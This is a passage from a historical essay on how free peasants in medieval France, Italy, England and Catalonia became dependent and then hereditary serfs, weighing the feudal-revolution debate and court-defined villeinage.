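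Descendants could also struggle to show how their servitude had begun. Few self-sale documents survive from before the eleventh century, and Rio notes that courts usually relied on witnesses' memories of a family's service. In 847 some of the people of Courtisols, near Châlons in northern France, claimed in court that they ought to be free by birth. According to the record in *Sources and translations* (2015), seven very old men testified that the claimants' origin "had been bought by the lord's price". The claimants gave way and promised to resume the service they had withheld. *The village in crisis* adds that the witnesses were the claimants' neighbours, and that their lord, an archbishop, had split the village by intervening.

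The old men did not explain what kind of purchase they meant. The lord might have bought the claimants' ancestors from another owner, or the ancestors might have been free and sold themselves in a bad year. If they had sold themselves on limited terms, nobody in court mentioned it.

The monks of Marmoutier sometimes acted without going to court. Gandelbert, a man from Vendôme whom they regarded as their serf, refused to admit it. Odo, the prior, seized him and kept him in prison for a long time, until he confessed. Gandelbert and his wife Girberga then came to the monks' meeting room and placed four pennies on their heads before witnesses who included three of the abbey's cooks.

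## How protectors became judges and tax collectors

In the 750s, a free farmer had a poor chance in the public court if his opponent was the count who presided over it, but the court still belonged to the king, who could replace the count. By about 1100, in parts of France and Italy, the lord who offered a farmer protection might also hold the nearest court and keep its fines. Kings had granted some of this power in writing, and their own officials and the holders of castles had taken most of the rest.

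### Land the count could not enter

An immunity was a royal grant that kept public officials off a lord's land and left the lord to administer justice and collect dues there. The Ames Foundation collection includes a seventh-century Frankish model for one. In it, the king tells his officers that "no public official may enter the lands which his church holds" to try cases or collect taxes. Officials also may not demand lodging or seize supplies or pledges there. The bishop is to receive all the revenue the treasury could have claimed from the inhabitants, "whether they be freemen or slaves".

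Free tenants could benefit from this, because hosting visiting officials was expensive. But they paid no less tax than before, because the bishop's agents now collected it. The king had shut out the officials who would otherwise have held court on the estate, which left the bishop to settle disputes there, even though the king had not explicitly given him a court. A tenant could presumably still take a case to the count's court outside the estate, but if he won, the count's men could not come in and seize a pledge from his opponent.

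The grant also covered any land the church might receive later. A smallholder who gave his farm to a bishop and borrowed it back therefore seems to have also moved it out of the count's reach. He may have been glad of that, but his children would have had more reason to regret it if they later quarrelled with the bishop over the terms.

Laymen could receive immunities too. The University of Oregon's *Fiefs and Jurisdiction* prints a model grant from the same century in which the king rewards a loyal follower with a whole estate and the people on it. No official may enter to collect the king's share of court fines, and the new owner may leave everything to his heirs. This grant was narrower than the bishop's, but it let a private landowner profit when somebody on his estate lost a case.

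Protection and jurisdiction could come from different people, as they did in Montecchio, a village in north-eastern Italy. Alessio Fiore (2018), in *Refiguring Local Power and Legitimacy in the Kingdom of Italy*, describes how the village's free landowners gave all their possessions to the abbot of San Zeno in Verona and recognised him as their lord. The abbey was then in a bitter rivalry with Boniface of Canossa, a powerful magnate, so the villagers may have been choosing the less dangerous side. Their gift did not make the abbot their judge, because free men answered to the king's officers and could not transfer that authority. The abbey therefore applied to the emperor Henry III, who in 1055 granted it *districtus*, the right to command and judge the villagers.

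According to Fiore, Italian lords usually built up such power locally, by acquiring land, attracting clients and abusing their position, and then asked the king to confirm it. Around 916 the clergy of Santa Maria in Verona asked King Berengar for a charter confirming their rights over three villages near Trento. They already had those rights, including *districtus*, because a bishop had left them the villages in his will.

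### The complaints of 811

Free men who lived outside any immunity still owed the king military service, and the officials who called them up could use it against them. In 811 Charlemagne's government listed the reasons men were failing to join the army (translated by P. D. King in De Re Militari's *Three capitularies detailing military affairs in the Carolingian Empire*). Poor men said that if anyone refused to give his allod (his own land) to a bishop, abbot, count or lesser official, these men looked for ways to harm him and had him sent on every campaign, until he was ruined and "hands over or sells his allod, like it or not". They said that neighbours who had already given up their land stayed at home in peace.

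The threat worked because campaigns were expensive. The rules of 811 required a soldier to bring food for three months beyond the frontier, and weapons and clothing for six. Charlemagne knew that a small farmer could not do this every year. Under an order in De Re Militari's *Charlemagne's way of raising troops*, four men with one manse of land each were to form a group, with one going to war and the other three helping to equip him. If they took turns, each would serve in one campaign out of four. But an official could ruin a man by picking him every time, and each order would still look lawful.

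Ignoring the summons was not much cheaper. Under a scale of fines from 805, in Fordham University's *Capitulary of Diedenhofen*, a man whose movable goods were worth six pounds of silver owed three, and a man with three pounds' worth owed a pound and a half. Each lost half of what he had, though the collectors were to leave his wife and children their clothes. A man with two pounds' worth lost a quarter. At Boulogne, in October 811, Charlemagne set the full fine at sixty solidi, or three pounds. Any free man who could not pay was to surrender himself into servitude to the ruler until he had cleared the debt. If he died first, his heirs kept their freedom and inheritance and owed nothing.

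All this gave free men a reason to seek a lord even when they faced neither hunger nor Vikings. The officials who compiled the list of 811 noted that some men commended themselves to lords they knew were staying at home. Charlemagne's new rules let each lord leave two men behind that year, so each had few exemptions to give. Libanius's Syrian soldiers had sold similar protection by keeping tax collectors out of the villages, but they had not imposed the tax themselves. A count decided who marched, so he could keep sending a man to war until he got the man's farm, and then protect him from being sent again.

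These complaints were also excuses from men who had failed to turn up, and the officials gave no figures. But the orders Charlemagne issued at Boulogne fit the complaints rather well. He forbade counts to collect the fine themselves and gave the job to his envoys, the *missi*, who would pass on a third of the money to the count. He also ruled that nobody could take the payment in land or slaves. That rule would have had little point unless officials had been taking farms or the government feared they would. Because counts still received a third of the fine, they still gained when men failed to turn up.

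In the same list, the counts complained that people in their districts were disobeying them and going to the envoys instead. This is probably the most important line in the document for the history of dependence, because it means that in 811 a free man could still bypass his count, and that many did. They could do so only as long as kings were able to send envoys whom counts feared.

Counts were meanwhile increasingly treating their office as their own property. In 806 Charlemagne complained that men who held royal estates on loan were selling them and then buying them back, in the public court, as private land. In 877 his grandson Charles the Bald, about to leave for Italy, arranged for the relatives of any count who died to help run the county until the king could honour the count's son. Charles evidently expected the son to follow the father, but he also warned that nobody should be angry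 if he chose someone else, so the University of Oregon editor goes a little too far in treating this as official recognition that the office was hereditary. Still, a farmer who had fallen out with a count could expect to be judged later by another member of the same family.

### What a castle-holder could demand

The French historian Georges Duby's 1953 study of the country around Mâcon, in Burgundy, is the classic account of what came next. Duby argued that the formal break-up of the Carolingian empire around 900 changed little there, and that the great change came around 1000, when the men who held castles stopped obeying the count. As Charles West explains in *Reframing the Feudal Revolution* (2013), Duby distinguished these men from ordinary landlords. A castle-holder took dues even from people who farmed their own land, because they lived within his reach and he had taken over the king's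 right to judge them. Historians call this power banal lordship, from *bannum*, the right to command. It applied to free and unfree people in much the same way.

The free owner in such a district owed dues because of where he lived. Unlike people who had signed a commendation or a land loan, he had not asked for anything or given anything up.

The new lords mainly claimed the rights to administer justice, collect taxes and demand military service. *The ‘Feudal Revolution’ After All?* surveys four recent books on the subject. In one, Maria Elena Cortese shows that peasants in Tuscany had to build the castle, repair its walls and stand guard on them. In another, Fiore finds that lords in northern and central Italy extended their jurisdiction over free landowners, and that their demands grew sharply in number and weight in the decades around 1100. A family could therefore keep its farm but lose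 a growing share of what it produced.

In Italy the change came in the 1080s, during the civil wars between the emperor Henry IV and the supporters of Pope Gregory VII. Owners of fortified villages used their armed followers to control the surrounding countryside. Fiore quotes a complaint that the free men of Casciavola, near Pisa, wrote between 1098 and 1106 against the lords of nearby San Casciano. "After public power collapsed and justice was dead in our land", they wrote, these lords began to take their property, steal their animals and wreck their kitchen gardens. They also accused the lords of beating women in childbed and throwing the villagers' sons into the manure. People asking for help have a reason to describe the worst, but Fiore has collected many similar cases.

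Catalan villagers made similar complaints in the second half of the twelfth century, when they petitioned their rulers against local castellans. The petitions are full of accounts of murder, plunder and torture, according to *The Crisis of the 12th Century*, a London Review of Books review of a book by the American historian Thomas Bisson. In Catalonia, as at Casciavola, the main danger came from the nearest castle. To be safe from its garrison, a villager had to come to terms with the lord who commanded it. Economists have since modelled this arrangement as protection sold under threat.

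Some Italian lords were proud of their reputation. From the 1070s they adopted nicknames such as Manducavillano, "Eats Peasant", and Pelavicino, "Flays Neighbour", which became a family name. They used these nicknames in formal documents, even in charters from the emperor.

Fiore argues that lords could not rely on force alone once royal charters had lost their authority, because they needed their subjects to accept their rule and serve as soldiers. Lords therefore made written agreements with villages that set out what each side owed. Fiore knows of three or four cases before the middle of the eleventh century, about half a dozen from the next thirty years, and more than twenty from 1080 to 1120. A written limit on dues benefited the villagers, but less so if the lord did not feel bound by it. The Frangipane family made three pacts with the community of Terracina, south of Rome, within two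 decades in the later twelfth century, but still used systematic violence against it.

Evidence from Tuscany suggests that lords' changed circumstances can explain why they demanded more from their peasants at this point. Before the civil wars, many nobles lived largely on estates that the ruler had granted them and could take back. Paolo Tomei, who studied the nobility around Lucca, found that their wealth depended on such grants. According to *The ‘Feudal Revolution’ After All?*, this may explain why they had invested less in castles and pressed their peasants less hard, since they had little reason to develop land they might lose. When the ruler's power collapsed, so did this system of rewards. Noble families had also divided their lands among several branches, and a branch left with a few villages had to get more out of each.

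### Revolution or better records

Duby's followers extended his account to much of western Europe, and it became known as the feudal revolution. Bisson restated it for English-speaking readers in *The "Feudal Revolution"* (1994), with more emphasis on violence. He argued that public justice collapsed and that lords ruled arbitrarily over peasants they had recently subjected and often terrorised.

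Dominique Barthélemy thinks this contrast makes the Carolingians look better than they were. He points out that their own laws often describe powerful men oppressing the poor, and he asks whether the so-called public institutions ever prevented it. The complaints of 811 are evidence of this kind. Carolingian scribes wrote formal charters that presented a society in agreement, while eleventh-century monks described their quarrels at length. On this view, historians have mistaken a change in the documents for a change in society, and what happened around 1000 was a "feudal revelation". Barthélemy also objects to arguments based on how often the word *servus* appears in monastic records, including those about the serfs of Marmoutier.

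He is surely right that lords beat and robbed peasants long before 1000. Even West, who accepts that there was a great change, has found ninth-century counts who made peasants build unnecessary fortifications, collected war taxes in peacetime and fined people on flimsy pretexts. This doesn't show that the two periods were equally violent, and historians can't find out because, as a reviewer in The New York Review of Books observes, nobody has dependable statistics for either. It is more promising to compare what victims could do about such abuses. The poor men of 811 could complain to envoys and got new rules within the year, whether or not officials obeyed them. The men of Casciavola, by contrast, believed that no public authority was left.

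West's own explanation gives the Carolingians a larger part. He studied the region between the rivers Marne and Moselle, in what is now north-eastern France, from about 800 to 1100. Royal power there was failing by the end of the ninth century, but the powers of command that Duby described do not appear in the records as distinct rights until the 1060s. If castle-holders had simply taken over the powers that kings lost, these rights should appear much earlier. West thinks that lords had long bullied the people around them without any formal right to do so. In the later eleventh century they turned this habit into a kind of property, which they could buy, sell and dispute in court, and which they distinguished from their tenants' rents. He traces the change to Carolingian reform, in which kings spent generations giving great men clear titles and a defined place in society, until those men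 no longer needed a king to support their position.

In a review of the book, Ghosh (2014) questions West's claim that nobles opted out of royal courts which had nothing more to offer them. If they could opt out, kings were unable to stop them, and this looks very like the collapse of royal power in the older account. Ghosh also seems right to question West's suggestion that the produce peasants handed over was in some sense a gift. People who give to avoid a beating are victims of extortion, whatever the scribes called it. Ghosh's claim that no medieval government cared much about restraining lords' power over peasants is less convincing. Charlemagne did care at Boulogne, at least about free men he wanted in his army.

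Fiore has the best evidence that more than record-keeping changed, though it concerns Italy and a later date. In 1098, a monastery went to court at Garfagnolo against the men of some nearby valleys. It owned charters from Charlemagne and the emperor Otto I, which would once have been its strongest argument, but it began with the oaths of three local men. When its opponents offered oaths of their own, the monks brought out the charters as well, and the judges ordered a duel between two champions. Fiore grants that scribes began to write down agreements that people had previously made aloud. But other documents also mentioned such agreements in passing more often, which suggests that people were making more of them.

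The nicknames may be even better evidence on this point. Charters had always recorded noblemen's names, so a new habit of writing things down cannot easily explain why men began to call themselves Eats Peasant. However, the nicknames prove only how lords wanted to be seen.

If Fiore is right, Italy had a revolution about eighty years after the one Duby described. Elsewhere the change was less clear-cut. The abbeys of Stavelot and Malmedy, in the Ardennes, lost royal backing after 915. Local noble families got relatives appointed as provosts, who administered the abbeys' lands, and used these posts to seize estates. The German kings recovered part of the land later in the century. Nicolas Schroeder, who wrote the history of the two abbeys, places the decisive break around 1200.

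*After the Feudal Revolution* (Haack, Grabowsky and Patzold, 2025) collects essays by many of the historians now working on whether there was a feudal revolution, and several of them put the main change around 1100. In his introduction, Christoph Haack says the question has no answer because it depends on what "revolution" means and where one looks. He also notes that the contributors trained in Germany tend to reject the term, while all the others find it useful. The disagreement is therefore partly about vocabulary and national academic traditions.

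### Evidence that could separate the views

The ideal test would follow one village through the same kind of record for three centuries. A few villages have a record to start from. In the 820s the monks of Saint-Germain-des-Prés recorded what their tenants at Palaiseau, near Paris, owed. Walafredus, a colonus and the local mayor, held two manses with his wife. For each he gave a cow one year and a pig the next, some wine, a ewe with her lamb, three hens, fifteen eggs and four pence for the use of the wood. He also ploughed a fixed area, carted goods, and felled trees when ordered. If a list from about 1050 showed that a man in his position owed all this and castle guard as well, the guard duty would probably be new.

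But the monks listed their own tenants and had no interest in free neighbours who owned their farms. Those neighbours are the people Duby's castle-holders are supposed to have subjected. Historians therefore know little about what they owed in the 820s, and when they first appear paying dues in eleventh-century charters, it is hard to tell whether the dues were new or had just not been recorded before.

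Duby's case would be stronger if free owners in some places began to pay dues in the same generation that somebody built the local castle, and archaeologists can date castles without relying on scribes. Ninth-century or tenth-century records of free owners paying much the same dues to a powerful neighbour would support Barthélemy. West has already found evidence for his view in records of people selling and suing over rights of command separately from land. Evidence of such sales around 900 would count against him.

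If Duby and Bisson are right, most of the people under a castle had never asked its lord for protection, and neither had their ancestors. Bargains like the one in the Tours formula would explain how some families became dependent, but most would have become so because a stronger man moved in nearby. If Barthélemy is right, there was no sudden mass subjection, and commendations, land loans and self-givings remain about as important as they had always been, though he would add that they had always been backed by force.

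West's account allows that lordship may have begun with protection. A lord might have gained influence over his neighbours by helping or frightening them, and for a long time neither side could have said exactly what the neighbours owed. Their descendants were worse off once a lord could sell that influence to a stranger. In Fiore's account of Italy, lords often used violence first, and villagers then bargained for limits on what they would have to pay.

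On present evidence, lords' jurisdiction over free neighbours looks like the clearest new development of the eleventh century, at least in Italy and north-eastern France, and lords could acquire it without anyone's consent. This weakens the idea that people became dependent mainly by freely seeking protection. Jurisdiction alone does not explain serfdom, though, because a man could answer to a castle-holder's court and still own his farm. Serfdom could also develop without the French kind of castle lordship. *English Feudalism* argues that lords in England never had banal lordship, yet they had villeins.

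## How serfdom became hereditary law in England and Catalonia

In England, the king's judges defined who was free and who was unfree in the decades around 1200. In Catalonia, nobles and lawyers did this, and the king gave way to them. Enough earlier evidence survives from both countries to compare the serfs of 1250 with the people who had farmed the same districts before them.

### Commended men in Domesday Book

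In 1086 William the Conqueror's commissioners asked in every county who held each estate and who had held it under King Edward, before the Norman Conquest of 1066. Their questions for Cambridgeshire, which *Return from the Domesday Inquest (1086)* gives in English, included how many free men and how many sokemen lived there. A sokeman was a free man who owed attendance at a particular lord's court. The clerks often noted whether an earlier holder could have sold his land or taken it to another lord, so Domesday Book contains many short statements about commendation.

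A lord might have three kinds of right. Commendation was only the personal tie between a man and his lord. Soke was the right to a man's attendance at court and to the fines he paid there. The third kind was a right to dues from the land itself, such as rent, help at harvest, or fold-soke, which required a man to keep his sheep in the lord's fold so that they manured the lord's fields. *Soke, Title, and the Origins of Manors* summarises the historian F. M. Stenton's view that a lord could dispose freely of his own demesne but had only certain limited dues from land in his soke.

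A man could owe soke and commendation to different lords. The abbey of St Benet had the soke of six free men in Norfolk but the commendation of only one. Gray (1960) explains that if such a man sold his farm, the lord who had the soke normally kept that right, whoever the buyer was.

A man who had only commended himself to a lord usually paid no rent, because he owned his land. His lord gave him powerful support in court. If someone accused him of theft, the lord could in some cases swear to his good character and spare him the harsher form of the ordeal. If someone claimed his farm, the lord could defend his title. Syrian villagers had bought much the same services from their patrons.

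Many commended men "could go with their land" to whatever lord they wished. The legal historian F. W. Maitland concluded that lordship had become a weak bond by the eleventh century, and many historians have followed him. *Brought to Book* disagrees. It argues from tenth-century law codes that a man could choose his lord, but after that only death, the lord's consent or gross abuse by either man could end the relationship. This would make English commendation more like the Frankish kind.

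An entry from Berkshire fits either view. The father of a man named Tori could go where he liked, but had placed himself under Bishop Herman for protection. Tori then did the same with Herman's successor, Osmund. Whether or not the father could have left Herman during his lifetime, his commendation did not carry over to his son, who had to make his own.

Commendation was becoming something that lords could inherit and divide. One free man had commended one-third of himself to Wulfsige and the rest to Wulfsige's two brothers, presumably because the three had divided their father's rights. Elsewhere the clerks recorded that a man could sell his land but that "the commendation" would remain with his lord, so the buyer took on that lord along with the land.

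### What the Normans did with commendation

William gave the estates of English lords to his followers, who generally claimed whatever their English predecessors had held, so it mattered a great deal whether a commended man's farm counted as part of his lord's estate. In Essex, a free man had become the man of Ranulf Peverel's predecessor after William's accession, but the clerk noted that he had not given that lord his land. By 1086 Ranulf held it nonetheless and had granted it to a tenant. In Norfolk, Robert Malet claimed eighteen free men, three of them by commendation alone. British History Online's *Conington* (1989) records that at Conington in Cambridgeshire, lordship over the land of eight sokemen passed to Gilbert of Ghent along with the estate of Ulf, their former lord.

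An arrangement that had required very little of the protected man therefore gave a foreign lord a claim to his farm. Even if the original agreement was fair, it left the man at risk from whoever might inherit the protector's side of it.

Cambridgeshire had at least 900 sokemen before the Conquest, counting only those the clerks explicitly called sokemen. In 1086 it had about 213, and that figure may be too high. It also had 1,902 villeins and more than 2,000 smallholders and cottagers. At Meldreth, fifteen sokemen had held one piece of land, ten of them under the soke of the abbey of Ely and five as the men of Earl Ælfgar. Twenty years later a Norman had a manor there, with a new demesne farm and fifteen smallholders. At Orwell, six sokemen had answered to five lords, including the king and the archbishop of Canterbury. By 1086 everyone on the land answered to Earl Roger, who kept a third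 of it for himself.

The fifteen smallholders of Meldreth may have been the earlier sokemen or their sons, but the clerks recorded no names, and some sokemen may have left or died. Norman clerks may also have relabelled a few people whose lives had hardly changed. Even so, the new demesne at Meldreth must have come from land that other people had farmed.

Taxation made small owners vulnerable too. A lord was responsible to the king for the geld, the land tax, on his villeins' holdings, and a man who paid the tax on a piece of land had a good claim to it. According to a monk of Worcester, if a landowner in King Cnut's time didn't pay within four days, anyone who paid for him could have the land. After the Conquest, a sheriff named Peter seized a sokeman's farm for unpaid geld, although the men of the county said it had never owed any.

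The Conquest did not have this effect everywhere. Sokemen still made up nearly half the recorded rural population of Lincolnshire in 1086. The villeins of Domesday Book were not serfs in the later sense, since *villanus* meant only a villager. Six villeins from each Cambridgeshire village gave sworn evidence to William's commissioners. In a dispute in Hampshire, one side offered the oaths of villeins and reeves to prove that a former landholder had been free to choose his lord. The other side had brought the "better" men of the county, who refused to accept the offer. So country people already had trouble getting their testimony accepted, but they still took part in a public inquiry about land.

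### The writ that villeins could not use

From the 1160s Henry II's government offered landholders quicker remedies in the royal courts. The best known was novel disseisin. A man evicted from his land bought a writ, a written royal order, and the sheriff assembled a jury of neighbours to say whether the defendant had unjustly dispossessed him of his "free tenement". Another remedy, mort d'ancestor, helped an heir recover land that a close relative had held at death. A small farmer could use either remedy against his own lord if he was free and held his land freely.

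The judges therefore had to decide who met this condition. In *King, Lords, and Peasants in Medieval England* (1980), the historian Paul Hyams argued that common-law villeinage was "born out of the courts' need to define the groups" entitled to the new remedies. *Neifs and Villeins in Later Medieval England* (Coss 2014) summarises his account. On this view, no king or parliament decided to enserf the English peasantry. Two neighbours might owe their lords much the same work in 1150 and in 1220, but by 1220 only one of them could recover his farm in the king's court.

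According to Vinogradoff's *Villainage in England* (1892), a lord facing such a claim had only to assert his right over the plaintiff's person and refuse to discuss anything else, including what he had done. In 1202 a Berkshire man claimed some land, and his opponent replied that the claimant was a villein by birth, which made the claim inadmissible. The lord did have to show that the plaintiff was his own villein and not somebody else's.

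If the plaintiff denied it, the court turned to evidence of status:

- **Descent.** A lord could show that the man's relatives owed villein services.
- **Marriage payments.** Merchet was the sum a villein paid for leave to marry off a daughter. It became the most telling single sign of villeinage.
- **Tallage.** A lord could tax his villeins at will, but a careful litigant did not rely on this alone.
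- **Labour services.** In most cases the court probably applied a rough test of the work that went with the holding.

The history of tallage shows how judges and administrators sharpened a once vague difference between free and unfree peasants. In the twelfth century lords asked both for financial help. Bailey, in *Tallage-at-Will in Later Medieval England*, explains that lawyers separated the two from the 1220s. Because a free man owned his goods, his lord needed a reason and some form of consent, whereas a villein's goods belonged to his lord, who needed neither. By the 1240s liability to tallage at will had become one of the two strongest proofs of villeinage. Most lords charged a fixed sum by 1300, but they kept writing "at the will of the lord" in their records so that nobody could later dispute the status of the land.

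A free man could also hold villein land. He stayed free, but he could not defend that holding in the royal courts. In theory his children were free too, but lords found descent difficult to prove and came to rely on services and customs instead. A family that had done villein work for three generations would therefore have found it harder to show that it had once been free. Carolingian courts had created the same difficulty by treating long service as a sign of unfreedom.

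A lord's claim on people born villeins extended to their descendants. In the early thirteenth century Sir Walter Deyville gave the hamlet of Biggin, in Warwickshire, to Coventry Priory with the services of its inhabitants and all their offspring. Maitland pointed out that the Latin word for the offspring, *sequela*, was also the word for the young of cattle. In 1350 the abbot of Vale Royal claimed the right to tax his villeins as he pleased and to have "all the profit and progeny" of them.

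The law thus merged the descendants of Anglo-Saxon slaves and of Domesday villagers into a single class of villeins, and lawyers used *servus*, *nativus*, *rusticus* and *villanus* as synonyms. Bloch and Fustel disagreed about whether serfs descended from slaves or from free people, but each would have been partly right about the same English village.

### How much the courts created

Hyams did not think that the judges invented dependence, and he called the idea that English serfdom began only in the late twelfth century "patently absurd". The judges could test status by labour services and marriage payments only because lords were already demanding them. Lawyers of the time believed that the Conquest had forced free men to accept unfree services. Domesday Book gives this view some support, at least for Cambridgeshire.

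The best evidence for the courts' effect comes from manors that had belonged to the Crown in 1066. Their peasants kept access to royal justice because the king was their landlord, and special writs protected them against increased services. At Chesterton, near Cambridge, the clerks of 1086 recorded two villeins, some smallholders and no sokemen, yet the men of Chesterton later had the legal rights of privileged sokemen. On other lords' manors, many men who really had been sokemen sank into villeinage. The king may have been a milder landlord in other ways, but access to his court probably explains most of the change at Chesterton.

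Historians usually estimate that villeins made up about half of English tenants in the later thirteenth century. Coss gives this estimate for the decades after 1250, when the records first allow a reasonable attempt, and *Manorial Officeholding and Unfreedom* adds that the proportion was often higher on the manors of great landlords. Using the Hundred Rolls, a royal survey of 1279–80, Kanzaka (2003) found in *Villein rents in thirteenth–century England* that custom was the main influence on what villeins paid.

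If half the tenants were free in 1279, peasants' status cannot only have declined since 1086. Free men and sokemen had been numerous in 1086 only in certain counties, mostly in the east, so many free tenants of 1279 were probably descended from Domesday villeins and smallholders and had come to be classed as free. Some had gained little else. Many free tenants were cottagers with less than five acres, while some unfree men did well. Robert del Park, a serf of the Multon family in Lincolnshire, had a standard peasant holding in the 1340s and travelled to Lincoln and Windsor on his lord's business, with his expenses paid.

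Villeins kept some public rights. Criminal courts treated free and unfree people almost alike, and custom gave most villeins a fair idea of what they would owe each year. Their legal disability was narrower than a slave's, but it covered the disputes they were most likely to have, those with their lords over land and work.

### Protection around Vic

Catalan serfs had freer ancestors than most serfs did. In the ninth and tenth centuries the counts of the region later called Old Catalonia needed settlers, who got good terms. Freedman, in *Peasant Servitude in the Thirteenth Century*, writes that they typically paid an eleventh of the harvest, could move when they liked, and had working public courts. In the eleventh century the nobles overpowered the counts, and some peasants near castles had to give up a quarter or even half of their crops. But in most of Old Catalonia peasants went on buying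 and selling land, and few had to stay on it.

In the twelfth century, lords on the plain of Vic, north of Barcelona, sold peasants protection, which the documents call *baiulia*. The peasant made a payment and acknowledged the lord's rather vague authority. The lord did not need to own the land. Some of the lords were Templars and Hospitallers, members of religious orders of knights.

Freedman cites four protection agreements from 1178 to 1193 in which the peasant bought only protection. In four others, from 1208 to 1237, the peasant also declared himself the lord's man in a servile sense. Of the Catalan evidence, these later agreements come closest to the familiar story of protection turning into bondage. Freedman offers the documents only as examples, so the change may have been less neat than their dates suggest. It also took place under fairly strong rulers in a growing economy, when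 a peasant had less reason to fear the collapse of public order than in 1050.

Earlier contracts had sometimes required a tenant to live on his farm, even for life, but they did not bind his descendants. A tenant who left probably lost only the land. In the new charters, peasants acknowledged that their bodies and goods belonged to the lord, bound their descendants, and gave up any right to claim freedom by taking refuge elsewhere or by the passage of time. To leave, they had to buy their freedom. Historians name Catalan serfs after this payment, the redemption or *remença*.

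Such commendations became routine around 1200, according to *Changes in the status of peasants* (Freedman 1991). The first surviving register of the notaries of Vic, for 1231, contains eight of them, along with thirteen charters in which people recognised that they were already serfs and twelve in which serfs bought their freedom. People were leaving serfdom about as often as they were entering it by a new agreement. But people who bought their freedom from one lord usually became the serfs of another soon afterwards, and sometimes the new lord had provided the money.

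Lawyers had a reason to want commendations in writing, because Roman law made it difficult for a free person to lower his own status. Pere Albert, a jurist writing around 1250, thought that a written commendation could do so, at least to some extent. Later lawyers found support in *adscripticius*, the Roman word for a colonus listed in the tax register. They misread it as meaning somebody who had signed away part of his freedom, and this encouraged them to draw up more charters. Richard Fitz Neal, Henry II's treasurer, had also used the term for English villeins, although neither England nor Catalonia had a Roman poll tax for which people could be registered.

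### The rulings of 1202 and 1283

In 1202 the Catalan nobles obtained a ruling from an assembly at Cervera that a lord who mistreated his peasants or took their property did not have to answer to the king for it. Freedman has considerable doubts about what the assembly enacted. By about 1270, though, the standard commentary on Catalan law cited the ruling as making mistreatment lawful, even though by its own account this went against Roman law, Gothic law and the Catalan code itself. The Catalan historian Benito i Monclús writes more cautiously that the ruling indirectly legitimised the nobles' right of mistreatment. At least one lord used this right in practice, since peasants near Castellfollit complained about him in the early fourteenth century.

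Catalan lords had seized and beaten peasants long before 1202, as the petitions against twelfth-century castellans show. Freedman argues that the ruling still made a large difference. Violence without legal sanction is banditry, and its victims can hope that the authorities will stop it. After 1202 a lord's serf could no longer expect that. The men of Casciavola had complained that justice was dead in their land, whereas in Catalonia the king's courts were working but had agreed not to hear the serfs.

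A second assembly, at Barcelona in 1283, ruled that peasants from places where redemption payments were customary could not move to the king's own lands unless they had paid. The king gave up a chance to draw tenants away from his nobles. Lawyers later treated the ruling as the legal basis for tying these peasants to the land.

Serfs also owed payments called the *mals usos*, or "bad customs". A lord could typically take a third of a peasant's movable goods if he died without a will (*intestia*) or without a male heir (*exorquia*), or if his wife committed adultery (*cugucia*). Making a will should have prevented the first charge, but lords could obstruct peasants from making one. In the eleventh and early twelfth centuries even nobles were liable to some of these charges, but by the fourteenth century lawyers regarded them as a mark of serfdom.

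Serfdom was common only in Old Catalonia, roughly north and east of the river Llobregat. In 1215 the abbot of Sant Llorenç del Munt claimed Ramon Fabre as his serf, arguing that all the abbey's tenants on its side of the river were serfs, but he lost the case. Within a few decades Pere Albert was describing almost the same boundary as established custom, although there were serfs beyond the river and many free peasants in Old Catalonia.

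### The revolt and the settlement of 1486

Catalan lawyers were uneasy about a law that let Christians hold other Christians in bondage. To justify it, they told a story that Charlemagne had called on the Catalans to help him drive out the Muslims. In this story, the cowards who stayed at home became the first serfs, and their descendants inherited the punishment. In 1388 King Joan I ordered his archivist to look for a document showing that the time of servitude had run out. In the 1440s the jurist Tomàs Mieres argued that the right of mistreatment was invalid because it violated divine law.

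In 1448 and 1449 King Alfonso IV let the peasants hold assemblies and elect representatives to raise money to buy out the lords' rights. About 20,000 peasants took part. According to the record of their meetings, they claimed that the first serfs had been Muslims who refused to convert. Since everyone in Old Catalonia had long been Christian, they argued, the bad customs should have ended centuries earlier. This account was no more accurate than the lawyers' legend, but it was a clever reply because it accepted that serfdom began as an ancient punishment and argued that the punishment had expired.

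War broke out in 1462 and lasted ten years. The serfs fought for the king against much of the Catalan political elite, and an essay on Brewminate describes them as surprisingly well armed. A second rising lasted from 1484 to 1486. In 1486 King Ferdinand II issued a settlement, the Sentencia Arbitral de Guadalupe, which abolished the right of mistreatment, compulsory redemption and the other bad customs but left rents and landlords in place. The lords received compensation, which the peasants raised among themselves.

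This was the first official abolition of peasant servitude in Europe. English villeinage gradually disappeared after the Black Death as lords and tenants agreed on other terms, without a comparable abolition.

### Protection, conquest and law

Catalan peasants lost access to the king's court because the nobles were strong enough to demand their exclusion. English villeins never gained access to the remedies that a powerful king was offering their free neighbours. In both countries, a lord could answer a serf's complaint by pointing out that the complainant was a serf. A strong royal court therefore did not by itself protect serfs, and because it gave free men something valuable, exclusion from it left serfs at a greater disadvantage.

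Conquest cannot explain both cases. In England it imposed new lords on commended men who had chosen their old ones, and in Cambridgeshire it coincided with a steep fall in the number of free farmers. In Catalonia the lands that Christian rulers conquered from the Muslims in the twelfth century became the freer part of the country, because the conquerors had to offer good terms to attract the settlers they needed. Even in England the legal bond took shape a century after the Normans arrived.

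Earlier protection agreements explain part of the outcome in each place. Around Vic, some peasants obtained protection on terms that bound their children. In England, commendation sometimes gave a Norman a pretext for taking over a free man's land, but a lord claiming a villein in court did not have to produce an ancestor's commendation; he showed what work the family did and what it paid. Most Catalan families probably did not become serfs through a protection agreement either, since more of the charters of 1231 recognise an existing bond than create a new one, and the documents seldom reveal how the older bonds began.

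Legal change is the most likely explanation for why serfdom became hereditary and so hard to challenge. Powerful lords were common across western Europe, yet Normandy never had serfdom and Languedoc had relatively little. But lords had already made people dependent before judges and jurists defined their legal status. In 1066 some men in Norfolk could leave their lord if they paid him two shillings, and nobody took this to mean that they were unfree. Two centuries later in Catalonia, having to pay before leaving was the chief proof that a man was a serf.

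## Was serfdom a fair exchange for protection?

An English villein of 1250 could not sue his lord in the king's court, and a Catalan serf had to pay to leave the land. Some economists have nevertheless argued that serfs got something worthwhile in return. In the best-known version of this argument, *The Rise and Fall of the Manorial System* (1971), Douglass North and Robert Thomas called serfdom in western Europe "essentially a contractual arrangement" in which peasants gave labour and received protection and justice.

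North and Thomas called serfdom a contract, and said that a contract "cannot be unilaterally changed by either party". They knew that serfs had signed nothing, and wrote that a serf was born to his contract and needed the lord's permission to change it. But they thought the custom of the manor, the unwritten local rules about what each side owed, generally stopped the lord from changing it too. In eastern Europe lords later gained the power to change the terms alone, and North and Thomas accepted that serfs there became slaves in all but name. Their case for the West therefore depends on whether custom restrained western lords.

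### The tenth-century manor as a bargain

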